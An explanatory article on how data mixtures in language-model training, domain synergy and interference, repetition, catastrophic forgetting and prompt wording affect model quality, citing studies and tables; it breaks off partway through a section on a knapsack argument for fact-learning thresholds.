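# How mixed training corpora and small changes in prompt conditions degrade language models

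## What are mixed corpora and shifted conditions?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text and writes by repeatedly picking a likely continuation. Developers train these models on corpora, which are very large collections of writing. Almost all of these corpora are mixed, combining news, forum arguments, scientific papers, computer code, shop pages and encyclopedia articles that vary widely in style and reliability. People use the model under conditions that differ from those of its training. They phrase things their own way and ask about subjects the developers did not expect, and the world changes after the corpus is collected.

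When a model is trained on many kinds of text, its output depends on which kind the prompt (the text a user supplies) resembles. A small change in the prompt can change which kind it resembles, and therefore the output.

### Tokens, loss and the stages of training

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It is trained on next-token prediction, which means using the tokens so far to assign a probability to every entry in the vocabulary. Cross-entropy loss scores those probabilities against the token that actually came next. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, write it as the average of −log₂ p(y | x), where x is the context and y is the true next token. For a single token, the loss is one bit if the model gave the true token a probability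 of 1/2 and three bits if it gave 1/8. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss.

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) show in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that the expected loss reaches its minimum, the entropy of the training text, when the model's probabilities match those of the text. Minimising the loss therefore means matching the text, whether or not it is true. If three in ten documents with a given opening go on to repeat a falsehood, the loss is lowest when the model gives that falsehood a probability of 0.3 after that opening.

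Pretraining is next-token prediction on the full corpus, and it uses most of the training computation. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on a family of openly documented models, gives its share as at least 90%. In these models, a shorter "mid-training" stage follows, on more strictly filtered web pages, curated sources and synthetic data. Fine-tuning is any further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, narrower data set. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on requests paired with good responses, so that the model answers a question rather than continuing it with more questions, as a model that has only been pretrained might. Developers often add reinforcement learning and training on preferred responses. Together with instruction tuning, these are called post-training.

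Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. For Olmo 3, the successor family, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 45 billion tokens of post-training data, less than 1% as much. At four bytes a token, the pretraining data takes up 23.7 terabytes and the post-training data 180 gigabytes.

### What one corpus contains

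A domain is a part of a corpus that shares a source, subject, style or language. The data mixture is the set of domains and the share of training tokens that comes from each, and the mixing ratio is the share of one chosen domain. Gu and colleagues note that over 95% of OLMo 2's pretraining tokens are web text and less than 0.1% come from Wikipedia. The table compares the token counts in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* with those for the later family in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025).

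| Kind of text | OLMo 2 tokens | Share | Olmo 3 tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 3.71 trillion | 95.1% | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic papers and documents | 58.6 billion | 1.5% | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Computer code | 83.0 billion | 2.1% | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 12.2 billion | 0.3% | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| Scientific preprints in LaTeX | 20.8 billion | 0.5% | 50.8 billion | 0.9% |
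| Code for mathematical proofs | 11.8 billion | 0.3% | not listed | – |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 0.09% | 2.5 billion | 0.04% |
| Total | 3.90 trillion | | 5.93 trillion | |

Each source's share depends partly on how much text is available and partly on what the developers choose. Olmo 3's developers first gathered a pool of about nine trillion tokens and then decided how much of each part to use. They used a little over half of their general web text, but drew 409 billion tokens of code from a pool of only 137 billion, so the average piece of code went through training three times. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which documents a small auditable model, follows a simpler policy and weights each source in proportion to its size on disk, which gives a mix that is roughly 80% web text.

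"Web text" is itself a broad mixture. Ettinger and colleagues kept only English documents, removed spam and duplicates, and then sorted the rest into 24 topics, including politics, adult content, and science and technology. They split each topic into 20 quality tiers, so the single line at the top of the table covers 480 subsets. Such public documentation is rare. Ettinger and colleagues complain that much research into reasoning builds on open-weight models whose pretraining data is undisclosed. The Olmo 3 models have 7 and 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and their mixture may not resemble that of a larger commercial system.

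How the documents reach the model matters too. The *OPEN-1B* developers draw them in pseudorandom order, join them end to end with a separator token between them, and cut the resulting stream into windows of 4,096 tokens. A recipe may therefore follow a court judgment. Developers can add a source label, such as a web address in front of each document, and these labels have measurable effects on learning. Without a label, the text itself is the only clue to where it came from.

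### Three ways for conditions to change

A condition shift is any difference between the conditions under which developers trained or tested a model and those under which people use it. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025), a survey of machine learning in general, defines two kinds. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the relation of correct answers to inputs, P(y | x), stays the same. In concept shift, also called semantic shift, P(y | x) changes, whether or not P(x) does. The survey gives examples from image recognition. For a classifier that learned from dogs on grass, a dog in a raincoat against a dark background is a covariate shift, while a fox, for which the classifier has no category, is a concept shift.

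For language models, it is useful to distinguish a third kind of shift, the meaning-preserving change, which alters a question's wording or format but not its correct answer. It is technically a form of covariate shift, since only the inputs differ, but researchers can produce it at will, one question at a time, while holding everything else constant.

A model that answers questions about income tax can face three kinds of change. Rewording "What is the income threshold for filing a return?" as "How much do I have to earn before I need to file?" is a meaning-preserving change. If the developers tested the model on questions from accountants and the public then asks about tips and foreign scholarships, that is covariate shift. If parliament raises the threshold, the same question has a new right answer, and that is concept shift.

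Stable or changing results mean different things in the three cases. If a model gives incompatible answers to two wordings of the same question, at least one answer is wrong, and we can tell this without checking any facts about the world. A model's prompt sensitivity is how much its answers or scores vary in this way. A fall in accuracy among new users is more difficult to interpret, because the model may handle their questions badly or the questions may simply be harder. Under concept shift, the correct answer changes, so a model that keeps repeating last year's threshold is consistently wrong.

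The difference between the last two kinds of shift depends on what the prompt contains. If every tax question stated the year and country, a new tax threshold would appear as a new kind of input, and the correct answer to each full question would stay the same. Much concept shift comes from facts that users leave out. The kinds of shift also occur together in practice, since people in another country use different words, ask about different things and live under different rules.

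### How a mixed corpus makes answers depend on wording

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, set out the basic idea. Suppose that whoever produces a document first picks a hidden "concept", such as the format of a short biography, and then writes text that follows it. An ideal predictor cannot observe the concept, so it averages over all of them, giving each a weight according to how well it fits the prompt. With a finite list of sources s in place of concepts, the rule is

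p(y | x) = Σₛ p(s | x) · p(y | x, s)

Here p(y | x, s) is the probability that source s would continue prompt x with answer y, and p(s | x) is the probability that a text beginning with x belongs to source s. Bayes' rule supplies the second quantity:

p(s | x) = p(s) · p(x | s) / Σₜ p(t) · p(x | t)

The factor p(s) is how common the source is in training, roughly its mixing ratio. The factor p(x | s) is how likely the prompt's wording would be in that source. The wording therefore affects the answer even when it carries no information about the question.

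Suppose source A, a set of reference works, gives the right answer to a certain question 90% of the time, and source B, a set of forum threads, gives it 30% of the time. A prompt x phrased like A might have a probability p(A | x) = 0.8 of coming from A. The ideal predictor then gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. If the same question is phrased like B, so that p(A | x) = 0.2, that probability falls to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, even though what the predictor has learned is unchanged.

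With two sources, the sum simplifies to 0.3 + 0.6 × p(A | x), where 0.6 is the difference in reliability between the sources. The larger this difference, the more a change of wording can affect accuracy. Wording would have no effect in this way if both sources were right equally often, or if the prompt already made the source certain.

The weights of 0.8 and 0.2 follow if the two sources are equally common and each wording is four times as likely in its own source as in the other. Keep the wordings and make A scarce, and the picture changes:

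| Share of A in training | Wording | p(A \| x) | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | like A | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 50% | like B | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 10% | like A | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| 10% | like B | 0.03 | 0.32 |

When A makes up 10% of the corpus, the gap between wordings shrinks from 0.36 to 0.17, but only because both answers are now poor. To bring p(A | x) back to 0.8, the prompt would need wording 36 times as likely in A as in B.

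What a user sees also depends on how the software picks an answer from these probabilities. If it samples, the user gets the right answer 78% of the time with the first wording and 42% with the second. If it always picks the most probable answer, and all the errors fall on one popular misconception, the user always gets the right answer with the first wording and never with the second.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, come close to this behavior in small artificial settings. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained small transformers on equal numbers of sequences from three families of random sources, without marking which family produced which sequence. They then measured how far the models' predictions were from the ideal Bayesian prediction. After four tokens, four-layer models were within 0.0052 bits of it in one run and 0.0025 in another,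 while two-layer models were off by about 0.02. Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on tosses of coins with different biases and then presented a fair coin. As their formula predicts, the loss rose at first, because the first toss or two made a biased coin look likely. Even an ideal predictor's loss can therefore rise with a little more context before it falls.

Feder and Urbanke's most direct test of shifted conditions used a source outside the training family. In training, each token stood for a pair of independent coordinates. At test time, they scrambled the labels so that this reading no longer fitted. After 1,024 tokens, the transformer's loss was still 2.309 bits per prediction higher than that of a predictor that knew the true source. For the ideal Bayesian predictor, restricted to the training family, the gap was 2.299 bits. According to their theory, a gap of 2.237 bits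 would remain however long the sequence ran, because even perfect inference cannot recover when it considers the wrong set of sources.

The source-mixture formula is an idealisation, not an established account of what transformers compute. The experiments use coins and other synthetic sources. Xie and colleagues tested their theory on a small artificial data set, and their proofs assume that the model fits its training distribution exactly. Web text is not neatly divided into sources. Riechers and colleagues describe nested levels of ambiguity, from language to genre to author to attitude, and a prompt may settle some while leaving others open. A model of limited size may not have learned every source, and wording can also cause errors in other ways, such as through learned links between sentence structure and domain.

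Post-training complicates the picture for deployed assistants because it changes the weights the formula describes. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If that is right, a tuned model should start with a much firmer estimate of whose text it is producing, and the prompt's wording should change that estimate less. In a companion page, *persona selection model*, Anthropic is confident that the idea captures an important part of how assistants behave, but less confident that the account is complete or that it will still fit as post-training becomes longer and more intensive.

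## When does mixing kinds of text help a model, and when does it hurt?

An ideal predictor would lose nothing by learning from more sources, because it could learn each one perfectly, but a real model has a fixed number of weights and a fixed training budget. Each token of court judgments in its training data takes the place of a token of other text, and the model uses the same weights to predict every kind of text. Mixing can therefore help or hurt. Training on code seems to make models better at mathematics, while prolonged training on Bible verses can make a good translation model worse at translating other text.

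### Data synergy

Researchers usually describe the benefit of more training with a scaling law, a formula fitted to the losses of many models. The standard version is

L = L∞ + A · N^(−α) + B · D^(−β)

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L∞ is the loss that would remain however large both became. A and B set the size of the two avoidable parts of the loss, and the exponents α and β set how quickly each part shrinks. Since D is a bare count, the formula treats a token of Python and a token of poetry as equally useful.

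Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, drop that assumption. They define data synergy as the amount by which several domains together contribute more, or less, than the sum of what each contributes alone. For each benchmark j (a standard test), their law is

Lⱼ = L∞ⱼ + Aⱼ · N^(−αⱼ) + Bⱼ · D^(−βⱼ) · Πₖ (uₖD)^(−γⱼₖuₖ)

Here uₖ is the share of training tokens from domain k, uₖD is the number of those tokens, and Πₖ multiplies the terms for all the domains. The coefficient γⱼₖ measures how domain k affects benchmark j. Tokens from domain k lower the loss faster than the benchmark's usual rate βⱼ if γⱼₖ is positive, and more slowly if it is negative. If every γ is zero, the formula reduces to the standard law.

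For HumanEval, a benchmark on which models write short Python functions, the coefficient for mathematical text is +1.34. If mathematics makes up 1% of 100 billion tokens, its term is (10⁹)^(−0.0134), or about 0.76, which reduces the data part of the loss by roughly a quarter. This reduction is on the study's own scale, because Hamidieh and colleagues converted all scores to ranks before fitting.

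A further set of coefficients, σ, covers pairs of domains. It replaces D in the factor D^(−βⱼ) with an effective number of tokens:

log D_eff = log D + Σ (γⱼₖ + γⱼₘ) · σₖₘ · sₖₘ

The sum runs over all pairs of domains k and m, and sₖₘ is close to the logarithm of the smaller domain's token count. If either domain is missing, the pair adds nothing to the sum. When two domains both help with the benchmark, a positive σ between them has an effect like enlarging the corpus.

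The coefficients come from 52 open models of 70 million to 20 billion parameters, tested on eleven benchmarks. Hamidieh and colleagues sorted the training data into eight domains. Some of the clearer effects of single domains are these:

| Training domain | Benchmark | γ |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MBPP (short Python programs) | +1.44 |
| Mathematics | HumanEval | +1.34 |
| Code | IFEval (following instructions) | +0.88 |
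| Code | MBPP | +0.59 |
| Code | HumanEval | +0.47 |
| Science | ARC-Challenge (school science questions) | −0.54 |
| Encyclopedia | HellaSwag (everyday events) | −0.76 |

Among pairs, code with science has the largest coefficient (+2.55), followed by code with mathematics (+2.40). Question-and-answer pages with general web text have a coefficient of +2.39, though the 90% interval runs from 0.54 to 4.23. The clearest harmful pair is mathematics with books. Similarity of content does not explain the pattern. Hamidieh and colleagues compared documents by their embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) and found that web text and books were more alike than code and mathematics, yet web text and books showed no synergy.

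I would trust the effects of single domains more than those of pairs, but the voice of the evidence is correlational in both cases.

Many of the 52 models share a training mixture, the mixtures differ along only about two independent directions, and none contains more than a few per cent mathematics. Adding the pair coefficients raises the median share of variance explained in held-out models only from 0.906 to 0.912, whereas the single-domain coefficients raise the share on HumanEval from 0.41 to 0.92.

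The evidence is strongest for code, because 30 of the models come from DataDecide, a collection whose developers removed code, mathematics or forum text from some versions of the corpus. Without code, the data exponent on HumanEval falls from 0.45 to 0.18. Ten times as much data then reduces the data-dependent part of the loss to 66% of its earlier value, compared with 35% for the full mixture. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026) derives theoretical conditions under which two data sets together give a better exponent than either alone.

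Hamidieh and colleagues then trained new models on the mixtures that their law predicted to be best and worst for each task. The scores are bits per byte of the correct response, so lower is better.

| Task and model size | Equal shares | Predicted best | Predicted worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, 30M | 1.268 | 1.110 | 1.503 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), 30M | 1.818 | 1.779 | 1.935 |
| IFEval, 30M | 1.451 | 1.513 | 1.551 |
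| HumanEval, 150M | 0.868 | 0.721 | 1.058 |
| GSM8K, 150M | 1.643 | 1.402 | 1.591 |
| IFEval, 150M | 1.366 | 1.324 | 1.365 |

The predicted best mixture beat the predicted worst all six times, but it did not always beat equal shares. On GSM8K at 150 million parameters, even the predicted worst mixture beat equal shares. The law can separate good mixtures from bad ones on these tasks, but it does not reliably identify the best one.

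Hamidieh and colleagues call a negative coefficient interference, but it means only that a domain's tokens help less than expected, and they may still help. With a fixed budget, these tokens can have the same effect on the benchmark as harmful ones, because they displace more useful tokens. The result also depends on how the domains are divided, and *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists what counts as a domain as an open question.

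### Limited capacity and the number of languages

One proposed cause of interference is limited model capacity. Each new kind of text brings its own vocabulary, facts and patterns, and a fixed number of weights must store all of them. Languages make a good test because they share few words. Adding languages helps at first and then lowers quality in all of them, an effect researchers call the "curse of multilinguality".

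Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for this curse in models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters. In one experiment, they trained on 30 languages and varied the share of English. When they fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, the loss on other languages stayed fairly steady until English reached about 40%, and then rose. When they kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English, English could reach 60% of the corpus without harming the other languages. The damage in the first case therefore came from having less text in the other languages.

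In another experiment they held English at 40 billion tokens and divided the remaining 60 billion among 25 to 400 languages in two ways. The natural distribution gives each language tokens in proportion to its available text. Temperature sampling gives rare languages a larger share by making each language's tokens proportional to its available text raised to the power 1/τ. With their τ of 3.3, a language with a thousandth as much text as another gets about an eighth as many tokens.

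| Languages besides English | English loss, natural | English loss, temperature | English benchmarks, natural | English benchmarks, temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 | 50.1% | 43.2% |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 | 49.3% | 43.8% |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 | 49.6% | 42.1% |

Going from 25 to 400 languages hardly changed the model's performance in English under the natural distribution. The choice of distribution mattered far more. Even at 25 languages, benchmark scores differed by about seven points between distributions. Foroutan and colleagues attribute this gap to German, French and other relatives of English, which get more text under the natural distribution. Oddly, the English loss at 25 languages shows no such gap.

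The other languages behaved similarly. Their loss stayed stable under the natural distribution but rose by up to about 0.1 under temperature sampling, where small, noisy collections make up more of the training data. Changing the order of training did not help. Models that started with English, or with a few large languages, briefly got worse at those languages whenever new ones were added, and the average loss on the remaining languages ended up about the same.

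Foroutan and colleagues conclude that the curse of multilinguality comes from limited capacity and poor data rather than from the number of languages. Their evidence is stronger for data than for capacity, because they trained their 3-billion-parameter model on only 100 billion tokens, or about 33 per parameter. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model was pretrained on about 850 tokens per parameter, and a model trained that heavily may run short of capacity where theirs did not.

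Better text in one language can also improve a model's performance in others. *ÜberWeb* (2026) reports that better filtering of the English data alone raised scores in 12 of 13 other languages, all but Bengali.

### Conflicting gradients

Interference could also arise during training. The gradient of a domain's loss points in the direction that raises that loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If domains A and B have gradients g_A and g_B, a small training step on A alone with learning rate η changes B's loss by about −η(g_A · g_B). The step helps B when the dot product is positive and harms it when negative.

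To compare pairs of domains, researchers divide out the lengths of the gradients and obtain the cosine similarity:

cos(g_A, g_B) = (g_A · g_B) / (‖g_A‖ ‖g_B‖)

The cosine similarity between two domains' gradients runs from 1, when training on either domain would change the model in the same way, through 0, when the domains do not affect each other, to −1, when the changes would be opposite. *PiKE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tracked this similarity while training a 1-billion-parameter model on six languages and a 750-million-parameter model on English text from six domains.

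They found little conflict. Similarities started high and fell during training, but those between languages seldom dropped below −0.1, and those between English domains stayed mostly positive. English and German were closely aligned. As a further check, they tried PCGrad, which adjusts gradients only when they conflict, and it performed about as well as ordinary mixing.

A similarity of −0.1 is a mild conflict. If the two gradients are equally long, adding A's step to B's reduces B's improvement by a tenth. B would get worse overall only if A's gradient were more than ten times as long as B's.

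These measurements are evidence against the idea that broad domains pull a large model in opposite directions, at least up to a billion parameters. Li and colleagues note that conflict is common in small language models and in image recognition. Averages over a whole domain could also hide conflicts between individual documents. Even without conflict, some mixtures are better than others, because a domain whose gradient is nearly at right angles to the target domain's gradient uses up tokens without helping the target domain.

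### Repeating a small domain

A third problem comes mainly from a shortage of text. If developers want a small, high-quality domain to make up a large share of the training mix, they must repeat its documents many times. After enough passes, the model fits those documents more closely but improves little on new text of the same kind.

*Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that up to about four passes over the same data are nearly as useful as new data, with diminishing returns after that. Olmo 3's three passes over its code fall within that limit. The paper's own experiments suggest that the limit depends on model size. The researchers mixed WikiText, 117 million tokens of good Wikipedia articles, with web text in training runs of 3.74 billion tokens, and looked for the share of WikiText that gave the lowest loss on unseen articles.

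| Model size | Best share of WikiText | Passes over WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| 30M | about 75% | about 24 |
| 124M | 35% | about 11 |
| 757M | 15% | about 5 |
| 1.17B | 15% | about 5 |

Even though the test consisted entirely of Wikipedia articles, the larger models did best when 85% of their training text came from elsewhere.

### What narrow further training costs

Developers often add a domain after a model has been trained, by fine-tuning it on a narrow data set. The model may then lose abilities it already had, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In *Data Mixing Agent* (2025), further training on mathematics raised a model's average on mathematical benchmarks from 8.9 to 32.8 but cut its average on general ones from 52.8 to 41.4. When the researchers instead used a mixture of general and mathematical text, chosen by regression on small trial runs, the model averaged 53.2 on the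 general benchmarks and 27.6 on the mathematical ones. A learned policy that adjusted the mixture during training did better on both, with averages of 54.0 and 32.5.

In translation, how much mixing hurts depends on the domain. In *EnSiTa*, Ranathunga, de Silva and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models to translate between English, Sinhala and Tamil, including NLLB-600M, a 600-million-parameter translation model. They measured quality with chrF++, which scores a translation out of 100 by comparing its characters and words with those of a reference version. Fine-tuning on 1,000 sentence pairs from a domain improved NLLB's score in that domain by 4.6 points on average, and using up to 25,000 pairs added another 3.9.

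Training on one domain sometimes hurt performance outside it. As the Bible training set grew from 1,000 to 25,000 pairs, NLLB's score on FLORES+, a general translation test, fell by 7.2 points. The same increase in government documents lowered the score by 2.1 points, while news, film subtitles and Wikipedia text raised it by 0.1 or 0.2. Across eight domains, the loss tended to be greater where the vocabulary differed more from that of the other domains, with a rank correlation of −0.71.

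Gemma-1B, a general language model that could barely translate these languages beforehand, showed no forgetting. Its FLORES+ score rose by 2.5 to 22.5 points, whichever domain it trained on. Ranathunga and colleagues conclude that forgetting affects models that are already competent, while a model still learning to translate gains from any parallel text. Size may also matter, since TranslateGemma, a version of Gemma tuned for translation, lost about 3 points at 4 billion parameters and none at 12 billion. But *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites an earlier study in which forgetting grew worse between 1 and 7 billion parameters, so using a larger model does not reliably prevent it.

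*Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) froze the weights of NLLB-200 and trained adapters, which are small added sets of weights, on one language at a time. In 39 tests on French, Hindi and Russian after reinforcement learning, scores changed by between −0.16 and +1.13 chrF++. These results may not contradict the Bible result, because the paper's comparison of training-set sizes stops at 1,000 sentences, where the Bible comparison begins. Freezing the original weights and training briefly may both have helped.

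The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing some of the old data into the new training. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) writes the resulting loss as

L_mix = (1 − p) · L_fine-tuning + p · L_pretraining

where p is the share of old data. The second term penalises changes that make the model worse at its original text. A little can go a long way if developers choose it well. In translation experiments, *Domain adapted machine translation* (2024) compared an equal mix of generic and specialist text with a much smaller generic set chosen to cover missing vocabulary. In most domains the smaller set, less than a tenth the size, prevented about 80% as much forgetting.

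### Adding specialist text earlier

Besides using replay during later training, developers can include some specialist text in pretraining. *Mix Early, Forget Less* finds that models keep a specialist skill better through later fine-tuning when text from that domain makes up a few per cent of the pretraining mixture than when it is introduced only after pretraining.

In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) show why a developer might overlook this benefit. They pretrained a 135-million-parameter model on about 10 billion tokens of web text, trained it on music-related text until it stopped improving, and then fine-tuned it on chemistry. In some runs, they also mixed part or all of the music data into pretraining. The music data totaled between 30 and 300 million tokens, so it made up at most about 3% of the pretraining data.

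Right after the music training, models with and without early exposure to music had nearly the same loss on it. They differed only after the chemistry training, when the models trained on more music early on had forgotten less of it. The general pattern also held for billion-parameter models and for instruction tuning.

Models that saw music early also saw more of it in total, so Feng and colleagues ran a second test in which every model saw each music document exactly once. Moving documents from the dedicated music stage into pretraining raised the loss on music right after that stage, but lowered it after the later chemistry training. A developer who will release the model as it is should save scarce specialist data for the end, while one who expects others to fine-tune it has reason to use some of that data earlier. All these results are losses rather than task scores, and the models are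 far smaller than current assistants.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* reports that the advantage of early exposure persisted at every replay level tested, and was largest for domains that were rare in the original corpus.

### How developers choose a mixture

With dozens of domains, no developer can train a full-sized model on every plausible mixture. *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides other ways of choosing a mixture into offline methods, which fix it before the main training run, and online methods, which adjust it during the run.

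DoReMi, an influential offline method from 2023, looks for the domains on which a model has the most left to learn. It works as follows:

1. Train a small reference model on a starting mixture.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, and keep comparing its loss on each domain with that of the reference model. The difference is the excess loss.
3. Raise the weight of the domains with the largest excess loss, so that the proxy concentrates on its worst cases.
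4. Average the weights over the whole proxy run and use them as the mixing ratios for the large model.

The method needs the reference model because some text is inherently hard to predict. Without it, the method would assign many tokens to high-loss domains even if more training could not reduce the loss.

Other methods treat the choice as a regression problem. Developers train many small models on different mixtures, fit a formula that predicts loss from the mixing ratios, search the formula for the best mixture, and use the answer in the large run. The data mixing laws proposed in 2024 use the form

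Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ · exp(Σⱼ tᵢⱼrⱼ)

where Lᵢ is the loss on domain i and rⱼ is the share of domain j. The fit supplies the constants cᵢ and kᵢ and the coefficients tᵢⱼ, which show whether more of domain j lowers or raises the loss on domain i. RegMix and the more recent Olmix also learn from small trial runs. As Hamidieh and colleagues point out, RegMix and the data mixing laws fit results at one model size and one token budget, so the formula itself does not describe what happens at another.

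DeMix (2026) tests candidate data mixtures without training a new model for each one. It trains separate models on the component data sets, averages their weights in different proportions, and uses each merged model as a stand-in for one trained on the corresponding mixture. Testing another mixture then requires little more than averaging the weights again, provided that merging weights imitates mixing data.

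PiKE adjusts the mixture during training. At regular intervals, such as every 1,000 steps, it measures each domain's gradients. It gives more weight to domains with large gradients, where there is more progress to make, and less to those with noisy gradients, where the direction is uncertain. Li and colleagues report average accuracy 3.4% higher than with DoReMi for a 750-million-parameter model. They also object that any method based on a small proxy model assumes that the best mixture for a small model suits a large one.

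### Do small trial runs predict large ones?

Zhou and colleagues tested one part of that assumption by checking whether a short training run could identify the best mixture for a run 16 times as long, with the model size unchanged. For the 1.17-billion-parameter model, WikiText alone did best in the short run, but a mixture of 85% web text and 15% WikiText did best in the longer one.

The short run did not reveal the downside of a large WikiText share because it involved little repetition. A model trained only on WikiText would go through the dataset twice in the short run of about 232 million tokens, but 32 times in the full run.

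Their correction is to shrink the small domain along with the run. If T is the number of tokens in the full run, h is WikiText's share and n is its size, the model makes Th/n passes over it. A trial run with a sixteenth of the tokens and a sixteenth of the WikiText documents makes the same number of passes:

(T/16) · h / (n/16) = Th/n

This change cut the error in the short run's estimate of the web share from 0.85 to 0.10. When PubMed abstracts replaced WikiText, the error fell from 0.70 to 0.15.

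The correction has less of an advantage when developers can run trials of more than one length. A straight line through the uncorrected results of the two shortest lengths gave an error of 0.09, about the same as the corrected single run. But for each mixture tried, the two runs together use about 19% of the full run's tokens, compared with 6% for the shortest alone, so the correction still saves computation. The correction failed for the 30-million-parameter model, where the error rose from 0.25 to 0.55. That model needed many passes over a lot of WikiText, and a sixteenth of the documents gave it too little to learn from.

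Zhou and colleagues needed more than one corrected trial length to find the best mixture of WikiText, PubMed and web text. Two lengths led to the best mixture they found at 757 million parameters, but they needed four to come close to the best at 124 million.

The best mixture depends on model size even when repetition is matched. The best share of WikiText was 35% for the 124-million-parameter model and 15% for the 757-million one, so a developer who chose the mixture using the small model would give the larger one more than twice the right amount. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) also cites several recent studies in which the useful allocation shifts with scale, capacity and repetition. To account for this, *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes including model size and token budget in the formula, fitting it on small runs and then solving for the mixture at the target size.

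The direction of an effect may carry over from small models to larger ones better than its magnitude does. When Hamidieh and colleagues refitted their law using only models of at least a billion parameters, the 13 largest reliable coefficients all kept their sign, but the coefficient for science text on school science questions shrank from −0.54 to −0.18. Small training runs may therefore help identify which domains to weight more heavily, but not how much weight to add.

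Zhou and colleagues also judged every mixture by its loss on Wikipedia or PubMed text, so their best mixture may not be best for a general assistant. Their longest runs used about 3.8 billion tokens, while Olmo 3's pretraining used more than 1,500 times as many.

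## Why can a model miss facts that its corpus contains?

Developers include encyclopedias and other reference works in a corpus largely for their facts. Whether a model learns a given fact depends on how often the fact appears, how large the model is and what else the corpus contains. At some mixing ratios, a model can see the same fact thousands of times in training and still be unable to recall it. Losses and benchmark scores can hide this failure because they are averages over many documents, so they can be good even when a model learns nothing from one small part of its corpus.

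### A threshold in the mixing ratio

Counting how often a web corpus states a real fact is difficult, so Gu and colleagues used invented people. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, all drawn at random. A program turned these facts into a five-sentence biography, choosing new sentence templates and a new sentence order each time the biography appeared in training. To test a model, the researchers gave it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and accepted only the exact answer. Guessing would be correct about 0.4% of the time.

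They mixed the biographies with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and trained models of the Pythia design, an open family, at sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The main runs lasted 32 billion tokens. The results for a 70-million-parameter model with 320,000 biographies to learn, averaged over three runs, were these:

| Share of biographies in the mixture | Accuracy |
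|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

At a share of 20%, the model did no better than chance, even though it had trained on 6.4 billion tokens of biographies. The accuracy of a 410-million-parameter model trained with 1.28 million biographies rose even more abruptly, from near zero at a share of 30% to about 80% at 40%. There was also a threshold in model size. When the share was fixed and the size varied from 14 to 410 million parameters, accuracy stayed near zero up to some size and then climbed quickly past 60%. Smaller models could learn the biographies when the share was higher.

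Gu and colleagues saw the same jump in both exact-match accuracy and the loss on held-out text. Exact-match scoring can make steady progress look sudden because it counts nearly correct answers as wrong, whereas the loss also reflects partial progress. The pattern also appeared with different batch sizes and learning rates.

Accuracy stayed near zero in two runs that the researchers extended to test whether the models needed more training. They trained the 70-million-parameter model at a 20% share for 512 billion tokens, 16 times the original length, which included each biography about 3,000 times. They trained the 410-million-parameter model at the same share for four times as long, but this gave it only about 200 exposures per biography.

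When biographies made up more than 40% of the training data, the amount of training the smaller model needed to reach 40% accuracy was roughly inversely proportional to their share, as it would be if only the number of exposures mattered. At lower shares, the training needed grew much faster. An exponential curve fitted to the results at shares of 30% and above predicts 2.7 times as many steps at 25% as at 30%. The model actually needed more than twice the number predicted for 25%.

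Gu and colleagues also found thresholds in models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, but trained them on only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens respectively, less than one token per parameter. Those runs are weak evidence of what models of that size would miss after full training.

Skills can also have thresholds. In a collection of mathematical web pages, the researchers replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope between two points. Accuracy on new slope problems again jumped at a certain mixing ratio and model size. One model reached 60% accuracy after seeing fewer than 3.5 million of the 99 million possible problems, so it had learned a procedure rather than memorizing answers.

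### The knapsack argument

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by comparing training to packing a knapsack. The best way to fill a knapsack of fixed size with divisible goods is to pack them in order of value per unit of space, highest first, until it is full. For a language model, the space is its capacity M, the number of bits it can store about its training text. The value of a stored bit is how much it lowers the average loss.

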